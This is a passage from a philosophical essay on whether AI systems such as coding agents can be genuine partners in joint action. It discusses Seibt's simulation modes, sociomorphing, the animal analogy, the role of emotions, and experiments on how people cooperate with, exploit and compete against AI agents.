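The philosopher Johanna Seibt agrees that philosophy needs new terms for these cases, but she starts from the view that robots cannot work in the full sense, so people cannot literally work together with them, rather than from a weaker notion of partnership. In her view, robots simulate parts of a social interaction, more or less completely. A robot that carries a box really moves it, whereas a robot that nods while someone talks may reproduce only the outward sign of listening. Her classification, the Ontology of Asymmetric Social Interactions, distinguishes five modes of simulation and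 applies them to each part of an action separately. Her chapter in *Sociality and normativity for robots* describes these modes as varieties of the "as if".

Fixing a bug, for example, might consist of reading the code, finding the fault, changing the code and explaining the change. With five modes for each of these four parts, there are already many combinations.

5<sup>4</sup> = 625

The phrase "junior partner" covers all of them. Seibt's scheme would let a psychologist record that the coding agent really changes the code but perhaps only simulates explaining it. It also describes each interaction from at least three points of view: the person taking part, the person as the partner's "you", and an outside observer. A manager may see a programmer and her coding agent as a team while the programmer feels she is working next to a machine. A researcher could test whether their descriptions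 differ in this way.

Seibt also questions the usual explanation of why people behave socially towards machines, which is that they anthropomorphise them, projecting human characteristics onto something that lacks them. According to Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be* (2024), a notice for one of her talks, she thinks people's response to robots and AI is closer to "sociomorphing". Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, explain sociomorphing as directly perceiving social capacities that a non-human partner really has. People treat a dog as a social being, for example, but evidently not as a small person, since they undress in front of it without feeling ashamed.

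In what Zebrowski and McGraw call participatory sense-making, the interaction itself produces something that can't be traced to either participant's intentions. Zebrowski's dog, for example, steals objects from places it should not be able to reach, brings them into view and runs off. The angrier Zebrowski gets, the more the dog seems to enjoy the chase. Neither planned this game alone, and each keeps it going by frustrating the other. Similarly, two people trying to pass in a corridor may keep stepping to the same side, although neither intends to.

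Experiments support the idea that an interaction can have effects of its own. Kyle Reed and colleagues had people move a handle to bring a mark onto a target, either alone or with their handle physically linked to another person's. The linked pairs were faster, although the partners often pulled against each other and many thought their partner was in the way. Malika Auvray and colleagues had pairs of people move along a line they could not see. Each person felt a touch when they met the other person, a fixed object, or a decoy that copied the other person's movements, and clicked when they thought they had met the person. When the two people met, both felt the touch and turned back, so they met again. This did not happen with a decoy, because the person it copied felt no touch.

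The second experiment gives a clear meaning to the claim that a partner has to respond. The coding agent is more like the other person than like the decoy, because its next action depends on what the programmer does. But a very simple program that turned back whenever it received a signal would also keep the pattern going. Two-way response can therefore show that someone is interacting with more than a fixed object, but not that the thing responding has a mind. Zebrowski and McGraw take a similar view of present robots. They describe the meaning-making as largely one-sided, though they expect this to change.

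An account of sociomorphing also needs a way to tell real capacities from imagined ones, since people can misperceive what a machine can do. Suppose a chatbot outputs that it is glad to hear a user's good news. If she waits for her turn and then replies, she is responding to its real capacity to take turns, but if she also feels that it shares her pleasure, she may be responding to a capacity it lacks. In both cases, she may feel that she is simply perceiving what is there.

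Another proposal is to compare AI systems to domesticated animals. Kate Darling, a researcher on robots and society, argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that animals are a better comparison for robots than human beings are. People have used animals for thousands of years for ploughing, carrying messages and companionship because animals' abilities differ from their own. A sheepdog is often faster and more alert than the shepherd, but it knows nothing about the price of wool. The shepherd sets the task and has to pay if the dog kills a neighbour's lamb. A coding agent fits this division of labour well. The comparison also shows that a working relationship can be close and useful even if the weaker party isn't a colleague.

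But the sheepdog has a life apart from its work. It gets tired, it may dislike one shepherd and obey another, and it can suffer if treated badly. Laws and customs about working animals have developed partly for the animals' sake. Rules for coding agents could borrow the part about who pays for damage, but the part about kindness would apply only if the agents can feel. A sheepdog also can't explain fluently what it has done, so people have had no practice with a working animal that can mislead them in words.

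### Whether a partner needs emotions

Franda and Sansò, in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, think that machines are not even quasi-social partners. They accept that animals and young children are, because these have emotions, though they lack an adult's cognitive abilities. Emotions do not make up for everything such partners lack, but they play a role in genuinely connecting with others. Franda and Sansò think an artificial system has no emotions and therefore nothing to connect with. They still accept that it can act with a purpose, so they do not call it a tool. They explore the view that it is a non-social agent, which can chat or trade stocks but cannot enter into a social relation.

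This position is attractive because it separates agency from sociality, which Strasser's series puts on a single scale. A machine might come much closer to full agency without becoming any more social. The argument is most convincing about friendship. Someone who learned that her oldest friend had never felt anything for her would think she had been wrong to call it a friendship, not merely that it had been a junior form of one.

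Franda and Sansò's argument is less convincing about many things people do together. Two removal men can carry a piano down a staircase without feeling anything for each other, as long as each watches where the other puts his feet. Franda and Sansò can reply that the men are still capable of emotion, and that this affects how they work, for instance because each would be horrified if the piano crushed the other. A defender of quasi-sociality could point out that the term was never meant to imply a genuine connection. The disagreement is then about whether "social" means coordinating with a partner, which the coding agent does, or caring about one, which it does not.

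### How people treat machines in experiments

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) investigated in *Algorithm exploitation* whether people cooperate with machines as they do with one another. According to a NOMIS Foundation summary, participants in nine experiments interacted with either another human or an AI agent. They played four classic games in which a player can do well by cooperating or by exploiting someone who cooperates, and a new game called Reciprocity.

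The trust game shows how such games can separate mistrust from exploitation. In an illustrative version, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, which gives each of them 70, or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing. If *q* is the probability that the second player shares, the first player gains on average by trusting when 70*q* > 30, or *q* > 3/7.

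70*q* > 30, so *q* > 3/7, or about 43%

A first player who thought machines were unreliable would trust people more often than machines. A second player has no such reason to hold back, because the first player has already trusted her. If she keeps the 100 points, she is exploiting that trust.

Karpus and colleagues found that participants expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with them. They cooperated less only when it served their own interests, so they were not simply careless or hostile towards machines. They felt guilty about exploiting a person but not about exploiting an AI agent. In *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from LMU Munich, the senior researcher Ophelia Deroy explains that people who realise a robot will always cooperate use it for their own benefit. She gives the example of autonomous cars, which will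 cause jams at the side of the road if no driver ever lets them join the traffic.

In Strasser's account, a sense of commitment consists of an expectation about the partner and a motivation to do one's own share. The participants had the expectation in full, but they were less motivated to do their own share when the partner was a machine. People may therefore be slower to become committed to machines than Strasser supposes in the most minimal case. Brief games for money are a limited test, though, and someone who has worked with the same coding agent for a year might behave differently.

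Willingness to cooperate with machines also seems to vary by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), a later study from the same research group, compared people in the United States and Japan. The Americans exploited cooperative machines more than they exploited cooperative humans, while the Japanese participants treated the two much more alike. If country does matter, reluctance to cooperate with machines is not a fixed human response to something that lacks a mind.

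In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes studied competition instead. Their participants played a guessing game for money, once against other people and once against language models. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked this out too, the best guess is about 22, and after *k* steps of the same reasoning it is about 50 × (2/3)^*k*.

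50 × (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>

After ten steps, this is less than 1. Perfectly rational players who all expect one another to be perfectly rational choose 0. Choosing 0 usually loses against ordinary people, because most of them stop after a step or two.

Participants chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against people, mainly because more of them chose 0. The difference came mostly from participants who were good at strategic reasoning. They explained their choice by the models' ability to reason and, unexpectedly, by their tendency to cooperate. These participants were using the intentional stance, since they predicted the models' guesses by assuming that the models would act rationally. They could have done so whether they regarded the models as opponents, as tools that someone else had set up, or as partners who would help everyone settle on the same number.

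### Why treatment does not make a partner

Strasser gives examples of people who have treated machines as more than tools. In 2018, Akihiko Kondo married a hologram of the virtual singer Hatsune Miku. In 2022, the engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the language model LaMDA was conscious. In 2023, after an update to the chatbot Replika, users felt that they were losing their best friend. Strasser also observes that neuroscientists use artificial characters in experiments on human social behaviour, which would make no sense if interactions with these characters had nothing in common with interactions between people.

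All of this is evidence about the human participants. An experimenter can study how people respond to smiles by showing them a drawing of one, even though the drawing is not smiling at them. The Replika users' grief was real, but that does not mean they had lost a friend.

The status of some things does depend on how people treat them. A piece of paper is money because people accept it as money, and several countries have made rivers legal persons. People could give a coding agent a legal or professional status in the same way, for example by listing it as a member of a team. But being a partner in a joint action also depends on what the partner does. If Ana believes that Ben is helping her paint the house while he is asleep behind it, she is painting alone, even if everyone in the street shares her belief.

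People can also fail to recognise a social agent. Strasser notes that ideas of who counts as one have changed, and that they once excluded women, children and people of other ethnicities. Those people had the relevant capacities all along. To find out whether a machine is a partner or a mere tool, one has to examine the machine, because neither participants' lack of guilt about exploiting an AI agent nor Kondo's wedding to a hologram settles the question.

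Mistakes about machines can also affect how people treat one another. The philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel worries that convincing machines will make people distrust each other. To see how this could happen, suppose a woman receives messages that claim to come from old school friends. Half come from friends and always seem genuine, while the other half come from machines and seem genuine with probability *c*. The chance that a message that seems genuine comes from a friend is then as follows.

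0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*c*)

If only 2% of the machines' messages are convincing, she can be about 98% sure that a friend wrote any message that convinces her. If all of them are convincing, she can be only 50% sure. She then has good reason to doubt what her friends write, even though they have done nothing different and she receives no more messages from machines than before.

Clear labels on messages from machines would reduce this problem. But Karpus and colleagues' participants cooperated less when they knew they were dealing with a machine, so leaving machines unlabelled might get them fairer treatment while reducing people's trust in one another. The loss of trust would be the same whether the machines are tools or partners, because either way the woman cannot tell who has written to her.

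The table applies the main positions on agency to the coding agent and shows what each would require of a full partner. Where a position's defenders have not discussed joint action, the entry is an inference from what they require of agents.

| Position | The coding agent now | What a full partner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Tool, unless it has connected beliefs and the concept of error | Beliefs, language and a suitable history |
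| Kantian | Tool, or junior partner if it acts at all | The ability to reject a principle for a reason |
| Searle | Tool | Causal powers like those of a brain |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Tool | An organisation that sustains itself, and further social abilities |
| Dung's profiles | Junior partner for some tasks | High scores on several dimensions, including acting for reasons |
| Frame-dependence | Tool in some frames, junior partner in others | To qualify in every reasonable frame |
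| Strasser and Schwitzgebel | Tool or junior partner, depending on the interaction | The abilities of an adult human partner |
| Franda and Sansò | Agent, but not a social partner | Emotions, as well as an adult's cognitive abilities |
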